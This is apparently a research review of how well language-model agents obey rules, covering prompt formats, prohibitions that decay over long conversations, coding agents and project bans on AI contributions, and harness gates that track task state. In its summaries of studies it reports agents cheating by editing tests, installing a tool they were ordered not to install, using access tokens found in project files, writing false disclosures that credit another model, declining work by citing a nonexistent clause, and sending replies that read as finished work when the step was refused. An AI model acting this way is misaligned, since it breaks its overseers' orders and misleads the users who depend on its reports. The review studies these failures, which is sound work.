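Tang detected no difference between the formats. The 95% interval for the gap between tags and full sentences ran from −2.6 to +2.1 points, so any real effect on these tasks is probably small. However, the models followed the ordinary rules more than 99% of the time, so a better format had little room to improve on that. The rules that went against the models' habits are a fairer test, and no format did consistently better on those either.

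The models' styling habit had a much larger effect. In two of the web tasks, the rules told models not to style pages in their usual way, and the models broke those rules in 81% and 90% of runs. One of the two tasks also demanded a single file, which conflicted with the required styling method, so some of its failures weren't due to neglect. Huang and colleagues similarly found that models do worse on rules that go against their defaults.

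Tang's automatic scoring counted 73 broken rules before Tang corrected errors in the scoring program and 47 afterward. Errors of that size could easily hide or create a difference of a point or two between formats.

Eliav tested up to 160 rules written as bulleted markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and no format was reliably best. The one large difference came with 40 rules, when Gemini Flash's compliance rate was 18 points lower for prose than for plain text, often because the model returned fragments of its own checking instead of an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

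### Which advice holds up

The best-supported advice is to write a rule as a direct command that states an obligation. The shop's rule, "Verify the customer's identity before you discuss an order", already does this. Changing it to "If you are about to discuss an order, the customer's identity should be verified" adds words, moves the action to the end of the sentence, and could lower compliance.

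The evidence for keeping files short mainly supports writing fewer rules. The advice to "phrase it positively" is too broad, and "state plainly what you want" fits the evidence better. There is no good evidence that any one position or format is best, so a developer can choose whatever is easiest to maintain, or use tags to save tokens. Contradictory rules are worth removing whether or not they affect compliance.

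A developer can't know whether explaining the reason for a rule, or rewording it in some other way, will help without testing it on the model that will run the agent, and testing again when the model changes. Trying three versions of a sentence takes little effort, but it may not be enough. Even with the wording that worked best for it, Claude Opus 5 left at least one function unmarked in more than a fifth of sessions, a failure rate that a shop couldn't accept for an identity check.

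## Do explicit prohibitions hold?

Developers often write their most serious limits as prohibitions, such as the shop's ban on refunds more than 30 days after delivery. The detailed results show that models often break prohibitions that go against their habits or the user's request, but obey many others. This is a narrower claim than the one some researchers make, that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions in long conversations while they continue to meet requirements.

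### One ban over 25 turns

Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models for *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, where "omission constraints" are prohibitions and "commission constraints" are requirements. Each model helped a software team investigate a simulated failure in a web application.

In the second turn, the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its rules. The file contained three requirements and five prohibitions, all about format, so code could check them. The user then asked for evidence and kept telling the model to continue. The user asked for a detailed written summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and Gamage scored that reply.

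The trials came in three versions:

- The plain version added nothing, so only the length of the conversation varied.
- Another version added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
- A control version added 20 descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, to show whether extra text alone has an effect.

In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 in the plain version obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It always included the required incident number over the same range. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

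The added tools affected compliance less than the conversation itself did. They lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no consistent difference in later turns.

Gamage ran the control version on only two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. With the cloud tools, the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule rose by about 13 points for Gemini and 7 for Llama. The neutral descriptions were slightly longer but produced only 38% of that rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so extra length can't be the main cause in either model. Gamage didn't record which rules the models broke, so the rise may not be specific to prohibitions.

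### The other seven rules

Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models. The table shows compliance at turn 5 and then at turn 25 in the plain version.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% / 100% | 57% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% / 100% | 37% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
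| End with an audit tag | 100% / 100% | 43% / 87% | 47% / 33% | 100% / 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% / 20% | 77% / 63% | 60% / 10% | 100% / 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% / 53% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| No headers | 100% / 87% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| No first person | 100% / 97% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| No "however" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

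Mistral's results support the claim that prohibitions fade and requirements last, but the other models' results support it less clearly. Gemma broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 trials and broke nothing else. Nemotron followed the requirements less well early on than later. Qwen usually left out the closing tag, and by turn 25 its average compliance was almost the same for the five prohibitions (79%) as for the three requirements (78%).

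Most of the decline comes from the bullet-point ban. The code-block ban also weakened in Mistral, but the other prohibitions mostly held in all four models. These results may overstate how well bans work, because Gamage ran no trials without the rules. A model that rarely writes "however" would comply with that ban even if the ban had no effect.

The final request probably made the bullet-point ban harder to keep. It was for a summary with a full timeline, the affected components and specific details from the logs. It didn't mention bullet points, but people often use them in such summaries. The rule allowed numbered lists instead.

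The request was the same at every depth, so it can't explain why compliance fell. Gamage attributes the fall to accumulated text drawing the model's attention away from the policy. But Mistral already broke the ban in 27% of trials at turn 5, when the plain conversations averaged only about 2,600 tokens.

Imitation is another possible cause. Once a model has used bullet points, it may copy them from its earlier replies, just as it may copy the incident number. Later summaries may also have been longer, giving the model more chances to break the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

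The rules came from the file that the model opened in the second turn, although Gamage describes them as system-prompt instructions. The system prompt only described the model's job. A model may give a file less authority than its system prompt, so the result applies more directly to a refund agent that reads a policy document at the start of a chat than to one with the rules in its system prompt.

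Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing passwords, so the two should fade in the same way. Nobody has tested this, as Gamage acknowledges. Models learn some safety norms in training, and these may depend less on the prompt.

### Why bans held up under extra work

Mittal found that models mostly obeyed bans on commas and particular words when they also had to do arithmetic. This finding agrees with Gamage's results where the two studies' rules overlap, despite seeming to contradict them. Gamage's models also obeyed a ban on a word in at least 90% of trials at every depth. In both studies, models often failed to write something required at the very end of a reply.

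The apparent conflict comes mainly from the bullet-point ban, which has no counterpart in Mittal's test. Mittal also used single exchanges, so the models had no earlier replies of their own to copy. Extra work within one reply may do little to make a model break a ban, but violations can still become more common over many replies.

If so, the type of rule is a poor guide to whether an agent will follow it. A better guide is how strongly the agent tends to do the opposite. The refund agent would probably avoid the word "guarantee" more reliably than it would avoid offering store credit to one angry customer after another.

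### Supplying the rule again

Gamage reports no trial in which the rules were repeated, despite writing in the abstract that repeating them restores compliance. The paper recommends repeating them at intervals based only on how fast compliance fell, such as at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen.

Those intervals are also too long for a serious rule, because they mark when compliance with the bullet-point ban falls to 50%. Qwen's interval applies only to the plain version, since with the cloud tools added, Qwen already broke the ban in 90% of trials at turn 5.

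Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting rule per conversation, such as a word limit or a fixed format, and checked replies at up to 12 turns. They didn't separate requirements from prohibitions. Six of the models both followed the rule and answered the question in 90% to 100% of cases, with little sign of decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both in 62.4% of cases.

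When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, the models fully recovered in about 62% of 79 cases. They didn't test a second try without the restatement, so some of these recoveries might have happened anyway. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, which may explain why repeating it didn't always help.

Repeating a rule can also make a model follow an outdated version of it. Zhu and Yuan tested a method that restates the rule before the model replies, in conversations where the user had changed the rule. When the method kept restating the old version, the models followed it in 74% of cases. Updating the restated text reduced this to zero. The shop would face the same problem if a supervisor lifted a ban on store credit but the harness kept repeating the ban.

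Repeating a rule helps much more when the rule has dropped out of the agent's context. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested whether models still follow a policy after a harness replaces the conversation with a summary. While the policy was still in context, none of the seven models broke it. After one round of summarising, they broke it in 30% of runs.

In a closer look at five of the models, the violation rate was 38% when the summary omitted the policy and zero when it kept the policy. For a GLM model, restoring the policy to a summary that had omitted it cut the violation rate from 60% to zero. These failures aren't instruction neglect, because the summaries had removed the rule.

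Summarising raised violations by 50 points for policies specific to an organisation, but by only six for safety norms that the models had learned in training. A ban on revealing passwords may therefore lose its effect more slowly than a ban on bullet points.

### When obeying a ban means refusing the user

Gamage's models could obey every rule and still write the summary, but other bans conflict with the task itself. For example, some open-source projects no longer accept code written by AI, so an agent asked to fix a bug in one of them can obey the ban only by refusing the user.

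Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, built RepoComplianceBench from 106 real bug reports in 49 projects. Each task tested one rule. Depending on the project, the agent had to refuse to contribute, disclose that an AI had helped, run certain checks before submitting, or hand a step to a human.

Four agents attempted the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, the two GPT models ran in Codex, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in a harness called OpenCode. The conditions were:

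- **Untouched:** the agent received the project as it was, with the policy somewhere in its files.
- **Reminder:** the context file also told the agent that AI-assisted contributions had to comply with the project's AI policy.
- **Quoted rule:** the context file contained the exact text of the rule.
- **Feedback:** after an untouched run that broke the rule, the agent received one message that named the rule and asked for a correction.

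The table shows the share of runs that complied. The feedback rows for disclosure and checks also count runs that had complied without feedback.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse to contribute | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refuse to contribute | Quoted rule | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
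| Refuse to contribute | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose AI help | Untouched | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose AI help | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclose AI help | Quoted rule | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose AI help | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the checks | Untouched | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Run the checks | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Run the checks | Quoted rule | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
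| Run the checks | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand a step to a human | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand a step to a human | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quoting the rule raised disclosure for every agent except DeepSeek, but refusal rates stayed between 0% and 10%. Only feedback clearly increased the share of agents that ran the checks. The general reminder helped two agents disclose but had little other effect. Most figures come from 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The handoff figures are less precise because they come from only nine or ten runs each.

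Yang and colleagues write in the abstract that agents never refused under any condition, which is slightly too strong. GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs when the context file quoted the ban, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in seven of 30 runs after feedback. Yang and colleagues also give reminders and quoted rules some credit for verification in the abstract, but the table doesn't support this.

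Most failures in the untouched projects weren't neglect as defined here, because the agent had never seen the rule. Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations came from the other runs. The quoted-rule condition is a better test of neglect, since the harness loaded the rule at the start.

Even there, the refusal figures also measure which instruction the agent puts first. The user asked for a fix and the project prohibited AI contributions, so the agent could not follow both. Ding and colleagues likewise found that models usually followed the user when a request contradicted a project's documentation. Instructions to run checks or disclose AI help don't create this conflict, because the agent can follow them and still provide the fix.

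An agent might also reasonably have thought that the ban didn't yet apply. It only prepared a fix and a description, which Yang and colleagues counted as a submission, but a user could still have kept the fix private. This excuse is weaker after feedback, when the agents were directly asked to withdraw.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This distinction fits the results better than one between requirements and prohibitions, because agents followed "Hand this step to a human", a requirement, about as rarely as they followed the ban. But every rule that agents resisted also stopped them from doing what the user had asked, so the study can't show whether they resisted because they tend to keep working or because they put the user's request first.

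The paper's suggestion that stronger models are more stubborn has less support. After feedback, GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever refused before receiving feedback.

In projects that banned AI contributions, GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without submitting anything. Yang and colleagues read the records and found that it had failed or given up each time, without citing the policy, so they didn't count these runs as refusals. Counting them would have made the ban look more effective.

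When told to disclose AI help, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes replaced a missing disclosure with a false one, crediting Claude, a rival company's model. This is largely why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after feedback. The harness has the name of the model it is running, so it could add the name itself.

### Stating which instruction wins

Two instructions from the same person can also conflict. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a specific order not to install a tool and a general instruction to be resourceful and improve the system. After reading some harmless forwarded material, the agent installed the tool. It later explained that the benefits must have cancelled the order. This is a single case, and a model's later account of its reasons may be wrong.

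A developer can try to settle conflicts between instructions in advance. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. The prompts included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals. With loose guidance, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of tasks. With stricter guidance, which included an instruction to evaluate the tests critically, GPT-5 cheated in 1% and o3 in 33%.

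The gain was much smaller on larger coding tasks, where stricter guidance reduced cheating from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. Models can cheat without editing the tests, so these rates don't measure how often the models broke the ban.

Telling the refund agent "Never refund an order more than 30 days after delivery, even if the customer is upset" would at least make clear which aim takes priority. The coding results suggest that such wording could help a lot or only slightly.

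### Whether a ban changes anything

Unlike Gamage, Dhuri tested agents both with and without a rules file. The agents had opportunities to take forbidden actions, such as using a web address marked "do not use". They tried to do so in only five of 90 steps, three without the file and two with it. These attempts were too rare for the test to show whether the file made a difference.

The rules file may have stopped an agent running a DeepSeek model from using an access token it had found in the project. The agent used the token in all five runs without the file and never with it, though in one run with the file it tried an administrator's token from a backup file instead.

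Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, looked at whether prohibitions help an agent do its main job. They gave Claude Code 18 rules, removed one at a time and counted how many of 35 programming tasks it still solved. Success fell by more than five points when any one of three rules was removed, which suggests that those rules helped. All three were prohibitions, while the four rules that seemed to hurt were all requirements. The other 11 made little difference.

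The most useful rule was "do not refactor (reorganise working code) unrelated code". Removing it cut the success rate by 20 percentage points, or seven tasks. No other single rule had a statistically detectable effect, and the pattern disappears if only rules that shift success by more than 10 points are counted. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to say what agents must not do rather than what they should do, but the evidence is weak. They also measured task success, not whether agents followed the rules. A rule can be worth having even if it slows the agent down, as the shop's identity check surely does.

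### Naming the forbidden word

A model can violate a prohibition just by mentioning what it forbids. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* includes a test in which models had to write without using a particular letter. Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times, and in 46 of those failures it used the letter while restating the rule. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those failures it used the letter while explaining that it couldn't do the task. A checker that only looks for the letter would count these refusals as ordinary violations.

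Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, examined a less visible effect, in which naming a forbidden word makes the model more likely to write it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is", and told it not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times, for 40,000 answers in all.

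For each prompt, Rana measured the probability of the forbidden word without the ban, written P₀, and with it, written P₁. A high P₀ means that the model is strongly drawn to the word. The average rate of violations followed this curve:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The formula gives about 5% when the model is very unlikely to use the word (P₀ near 0) and about 45% when it is almost certain to use it (P₀ near 1). The measured rates were similar, at 5% for the weakest group of prompts and 44% for the strongest, so the ban worked more often than not even in the strongest group.

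Rana then compared the forbidden word's probability without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁) in the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban. If P₁ is higher, the ban made the word more likely.

| Effect of the ban on the forbidden word | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised its probability | 27.2% |
| Lowered it by no more than 0.1, or left it unchanged | 32.9% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 39.9% |

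The ban therefore raised the banned word's probability in about a quarter of failures. It did the same in 12.8% of successes, though the model still didn't answer with the word. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability too little or barely changed it.

Rana traced the difference to the last few of the model's 28 layers, the stages of calculation that produce each word. In those layers, one set of components makes the forbidden word more likely and another makes it less likely. In failures, the first set had a stronger effect and the second a weaker one.

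To test whether these layers affected the answer, Rana replaced their internal state with the state from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this swap made the forbidden word more likely, as expected if these layers carried the ban's effect. The swap made the word less likely in cases where the model had broken the ban, which suggests that the ban's effect on these layers had made the word more likely.

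These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, published in November 2026. The first version, from January, didn't check how often its signs of failure also appeared in successes. One sign was that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the "not". This was slightly more common in successes (93%) than in failures (90%), so it can't explain why bans fail.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to exaggerate the danger. It is named after the finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. In the models, traces of a forbidden idea were much stronger than traces of an idea the prompt never mentioned, but usually weaker than traces of an idea mentioned without a ban.

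Rana suggests naming a broader category, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but hasn't tested this. It might help when a prohibition fails because it names the word, but probably not when the model is already very likely to give that answer. Results may also differ for larger models and longer answers. If the refund agent must never reveal a discount code and has no use for it, the shop can avoid the problem by leaving the code out of the prompt.

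## Is it enough to show an agent its task list, or must it be told or blocked?

Some rules apply only after something else has happened. A ban on paying the same refund twice, for example, matters only once the refund agent has paid. A harness can track what has happened and then show the agent an up-to-date task list, tell it what the list means for the current request, or block actions that don't fit the list. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared these options using the same models, rules and tasks. In the paper's own tests, telling the agent what to do usually worked better than showing it the list, and blocking added a smaller and less certain gain. In two tests designed by other researchers, showing the list did about as well as the stronger options, or better.

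### How the test works

The agent runs a simulated purchasing project. A brief in its system prompt lists 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier or getting an insurance certificate, and states which steps depend on others. Over 44 messages, a scripted user asks for the steps in a jumbled order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes what some of the others depend on.

Every step has a status. It is "done" if the agent has carried it out, "cancelled" if the user has dropped it, "blocked" if it depends on a step that isn't done yet, and otherwise "to do".

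Only a receipt can change a step's status to done, so the status stays the same if the agent just writes that it has finished. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line that combines the step's code from the brief with the work order number from the user's latest message. The number is new each time, so a program can distinguish new work from a mention of old work.

The program sorts mistakes into six types:

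| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Repeated step | Carries out a finished step again without an order to redo it |
| Cancelled step | Carries out a step that the user has cancelled |
| Premature step | Carries out a blocked step |
| Unrequested step | Carries out a step other than the one the user asked for |
| Omission | Fails to carry out a step that the user asked for and that was ready |
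| Refused redo | Refuses to repeat a finished step after an explicit order to redo it |

The first four mistakes are wrongful actions, and refusing a redo is a kind of omission. A project counts as a strict success only if the agent makes none of these mistakes, which makes it a form of all-rules compliance. Each project includes two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, a question about the cancelled step and one genuine order to redo something.

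Zhang and colleagues ran the projects in four versions:

- **Conversation only:** the agent has the brief and the conversation so far.
- **Status list:** the harness adds an accurate list of the steps and their statuses to every user message. The researchers call this a checklist, but the agent doesn't have to answer it.
- **Directive:** the harness works out which step the user means and adds one line, such as "step s10 is already DONE. Do not redo it".
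- **Enforcement gate:** the harness adds the same line and also refuses to record work on a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done, unless the user has ordered a redo.

The last version therefore combines blocking with telling, so it doesn't test blocking alone. The status list also has an advantage over the directive and the gate, because it comes from the test's exact records. For the other two, the model has to extract the plan from the brief and match each message to a step, and it can make mistakes in either task.

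### Asking again for finished work

In one ten-step project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order number, but didn't tell it to redo anything. The brief tells the agent to carry out each step once and, if the user mentions a finished step again, to confirm that it is done.

With only the conversation, Qwen3-235B, the main model in the study, repeated the step. With the status list, it noted that the step was marked as done but repeated it anyway. With the directive, it replied that it had already completed the work under the earlier order. With the enforcement gate, it cited the old receipt, so the gate had nothing to block.

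To find out why a correct list wasn't enough, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from the conversation-only runs, each with a single change.

| What changed | Share of replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Status list added to the user's message | 10% |
| Status list added to the system prompt | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
| Directive added to the system prompt | 9% |
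| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply removed | 79% |

In most of the repeats, the agent never mentioned that the step was already done. It checked that the earlier steps were complete and went ahead as if the request were new. The last two rows suggest that it recognised finished work mainly from its own earlier receipt. A list from the harness contained the same information but influenced it less.

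### Four versions compared

The table shows strict success in the main test, with 128 projects behind each figure. The 15-step projects also had more dependencies between steps.

| Model and number of steps | Conversation only | Status list | Directive | Enforcement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
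| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |

Without reasoning, the directive clearly beat the list in all four rows, and the gate clearly beat the directive. The list clearly beat the conversation alone in only the first row. The list also didn't help when Zhang and colleagues replaced the purchasing project with a software release, where strict success was 48% without the list and 44% with it. The directive and the gate still raised strict success there, to 78% and 93%.

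The agents' high scores behind the gate mostly measure whether the gate's records are right, so they don't show that the agents had become more obedient. A simple program that tried to carry out every requested step, whatever its status, scored 99% behind the same gate.

*FlowAgent* (2025) describes a similar, earlier comparison in which some checks advised the agent and others blocked its actions. Performance fell when the researchers removed the blocking checks, and fell further when they also removed the advisory ones.

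Reasoning narrowed the gaps between versions. With ten steps, no neighbouring versions differed reliably, and the directive and the gate didn't differ reliably at any project size. Reasoning didn't raise the gate's scores, because it sometimes led the agent to decide against work it should have done. In an earlier set of runs where the model reasoned, it declined 12 directives to go ahead, and in nine of those cases it cited a nonexistent clause about the project being terminated.

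Adding a missing instruction to the brief also helped. An earlier version didn't tell the agent to carry out each step only once, so repeating a step in those runs wasn't neglect by the definition used here. When the researchers added that instruction and reran the same 32 projects on DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, strict success rose from 16 projects to all 32, with no list, directive or gate. Without reasoning, it rose only from 4 to 11. A developer should therefore check that the prompt states the rule before building anything to enforce it.

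### What counts as doing the work

The agent sometimes refused a request but still wrote the line that records work. For example, it wrote "this step is cancelled, no action taken", followed by the code and the new order number. The main scoring counts this as carrying out the step. That is defensible because the agent was told not to write the line unless it was doing the work, and a real system might act on it, though a person reading the reply would see a refusal.

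Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a more lenient scoring that ignores such lines. For Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, it changes the picture considerably:

| Scoring | Conversation only | Status list | Directive | Enforcement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Lenient | 50% | 79% | 90% | 98% |

With the lenient scoring, the difference between the directive and the gate is no longer statistically significant for this model at any project size. The difference between the list and the directive also isn't significant on ten-step projects, so adding the list is the only change from one version to the next that clearly helps there. The smaller model still did much better with the gate on 15-step projects, at 97% against 77% with the directive.

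A test with real tools helps show which scoring is more accurate. The agent had to call a tool to carry out a step, so it couldn't carry one out by accident while refusing. Each figure comes from 50 ten-step projects.

| Model | Conversation only | Status list | Directive | Enforcement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 34% | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52% | 58% | 88% | 88% |

The directive again clearly beat the list, but the gate added little or nothing, and with Qwen3-235B it never had to refuse a call. These results support telling an agent to do its tasks, rather than just showing it the list, more strongly than they support adding a block.

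### Which mistakes remain

The kinds of mistake the agent made also changed, which the totals don't show. The next table covers Qwen3-235B on 15-step projects with fewer dependencies, under the earlier brief. Each percentage is how often the agent made a given mistake when it had the chance to. The agent could add any number of unrequested steps, so that row is a count across 128 projects.

| Error | Conversation only | Status list | Directive | Enforcement gate |
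|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 35% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Cancelled step | 23% | 15% | 11% | 0% |
| Premature step | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Omission | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Refused redo | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrequested steps (count) | 8 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The list greatly reduced repeats, from 53% to 6% on ten-step projects, but unrequested steps became at least twice as common at all five project sizes in this set of runs. The list may have encouraged these extra steps by marking them as ready. The agent also refused more genuine orders to redo a step, presumably because the list marked the step as done. Such refusals rose from 5% to 20% on ten-step projects and were more common with reasoning.

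With the later brief, the list cut omissions from 35 to 0 and repeats from 70 to 25 across 128 ten-step projects. The agent worked on cancelled steps about as often with the list (36 cases) as without it (37). But lenient scoring removes all but one of those 36 cases, so the agent had usually refused the step while still writing the code for it.

The list made some errors more common in the smaller model. On 15-step projects, repeats rose from 120 to 181 and cancelled steps from 29 to 73. Both still rose under the lenient scoring. The size of the problem is uncertain, because this model often wrote the code after stating that the work was already done. In the tool test, where it couldn't make that mistake, repeats rose only from 7 to 14.

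The gate stopped nearly all the wrongful actions it could detect. The remaining errors were mainly omissions, which it cannot block. Across 1,280 projects with the earlier brief, Qwen3-235B left out 68 steps with the gate in place. In 35 of these cases the gate's records wrongly marked the step as blocked, in 17 the agent declined to act, and in 16 the agent wrote the wrong code or order number.

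Even with a correct record, a gate can also allow an action the user didn't want. In the tool test, when the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the earlier steps itself and then the requested one. The gate allowed each call because each step was ready by the time the agent reached it. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't asked for removed these errors. Strict success rose from 88% to 96%, though with 50 projects the rise could be chance.

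### A list the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also had the agent keep its own ledger of finished, cancelled and outstanding steps, which the harness displayed unchecked instead of the accurate list. With its own ledger, Qwen3-235B had a strict success rate of 70% on 10-step projects and 79% on 15-step projects, compared with 55% and 59% with the accurate list.

The researchers suggest that writing down a status influences an agent more than reading one. This fits both the replayed moments, in which the agent relied on its own earlier receipt, and a comparison of memory systems. When the harness repeated the five most similar past exchanges word for word, strict success on ten-step projects rose from 38% to 67%. Memory software that paraphrased past events reached only 43%, even though it often included the receipt number for the step the agent went on to repeat.

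The ledger's lead nearly disappears under the lenient scoring, where the ledger scored 81% and 80% against 79% and 77% for the accurate list. Its main effect may have been to stop the agent from writing codes in its refusals. It also didn't reliably stop the agent from repeating steps. Almost every time the agent repeated a step in the turn when the user mentioned it, its own ledger already marked the step as done.

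A weaker model may not be able to keep a useful list of the rules it must follow. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to list the rules currently in force before each answer. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and its success rate fell by 19 points.

### Where to put the directive

Moving the directive from the user's message to the system prompt removed most of its benefit. Strict success on ten-step projects fell from 84% to 39%, about the same as with no directive. The smaller model's strict success on 15-step projects fell from 75% to 17%.

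Results with the enforcement gate also fell, from 98% to 66% for Qwen3-235B and from 97% to 26% for the smaller model. The agent ignored more of the directives, so the gate refused more of its actions, and the agent often didn't do the work the user had asked for.

The move changed both the kind of message and its distance from the request, so the test can't show which change mattered. But a developer who adds a line about the current request should first try putting it next to that request.

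At least for the larger model, Qwen3-235B, the directive's benefit came from telling the agent what to do. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a line to the status list that named the step the user meant but gave no instruction about it. This helped the smaller model but lowered Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects to 34%.

### Obeying the wrong instruction

In the main test, the user's requests used fixed wordings, and the harness almost always matched them to the right step. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword the requests in 64 of the 15-step projects for Qwen3-235B.

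| Version | Original wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Status list | 62% | 61% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% |

The matching was still right about 97.7% of the time. But each project had 19 requests to match, so about 36% of projects would contain at least one error if the errors were spread at random.

Most of the errors came from one rewording, "the major equipment acquisition", which the harness wrongly matched to a different equipment order. The harness then told the agent that the step was blocked or already done, so the agent skipped work that the user wanted. An agent given only the conversation interpreted the phrase correctly.

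These omissions don't explain the whole drop. Only 12 of the 27 failed projects in the directive version contained one. The gate version also had 12 projects with omissions but only two other failures, so the gate probably caught many of the directive version's remaining errors.

Neither the directive nor the gate handled unclear requests well. The researchers added 111 messages that could refer to either of two steps, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. It went ahead without asking in 31 cases with the conversation alone, 45 with the status list, 23 with the directive and 32 with the gate. The gate can check whether a step is ready, but it can't determine which of two ready steps the user wants.

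Errors in the gate's records did even more damage. Introducing them at random, about two per project on average, cut strict success from 98% to 41%. When the only error was a step wrongly marked as done, the project failed every time, usually because the agent followed the directive and skipped that step.

### Refusals that looked like finished work

The gate could also leave the user believing that unrecorded work was finished. At first, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, after the user had seen a reply that included the code and order number. With the smaller model on 15-step projects, the gate refused to record work 86 times, and 70 of the replies gave no sign of a problem. With Qwen3-235B, this happened in 9 of 27 cases.

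The fix was to tell the agent about the refusal straight away and have it write its reply afterwards. There were then 89 refusals with the smaller model and 17 with the larger one, and none of the replies read as if the work had been done. Strict success hardly changed. The counts are approximate because a program judged the replies by searching for refusal phrases. Still, if the shop blocks a refund, it should tell the agent before the agent writes to the customer.

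### Airline customers

The projects were synthetic, the simulated user always cooperated, and the tools never failed. Most of the evidence comes from two open Qwen models, neither among today's strongest. The researchers therefore also tested their methods on two outside benchmarks, again with simulated users and the same two models.

The first was the airline section of *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to the customer service tasks that Anthropic used to test its "think" tool. Zhang and colleagues had the model turn the airline's written policy into 16 rules that code could check against the booking database. They ran 50 tasks twice in each of four versions, with Qwen3-235B as both the agent and the customer.

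| Version | Success | Runs with a wrong change to a booking or account | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Enforcement gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

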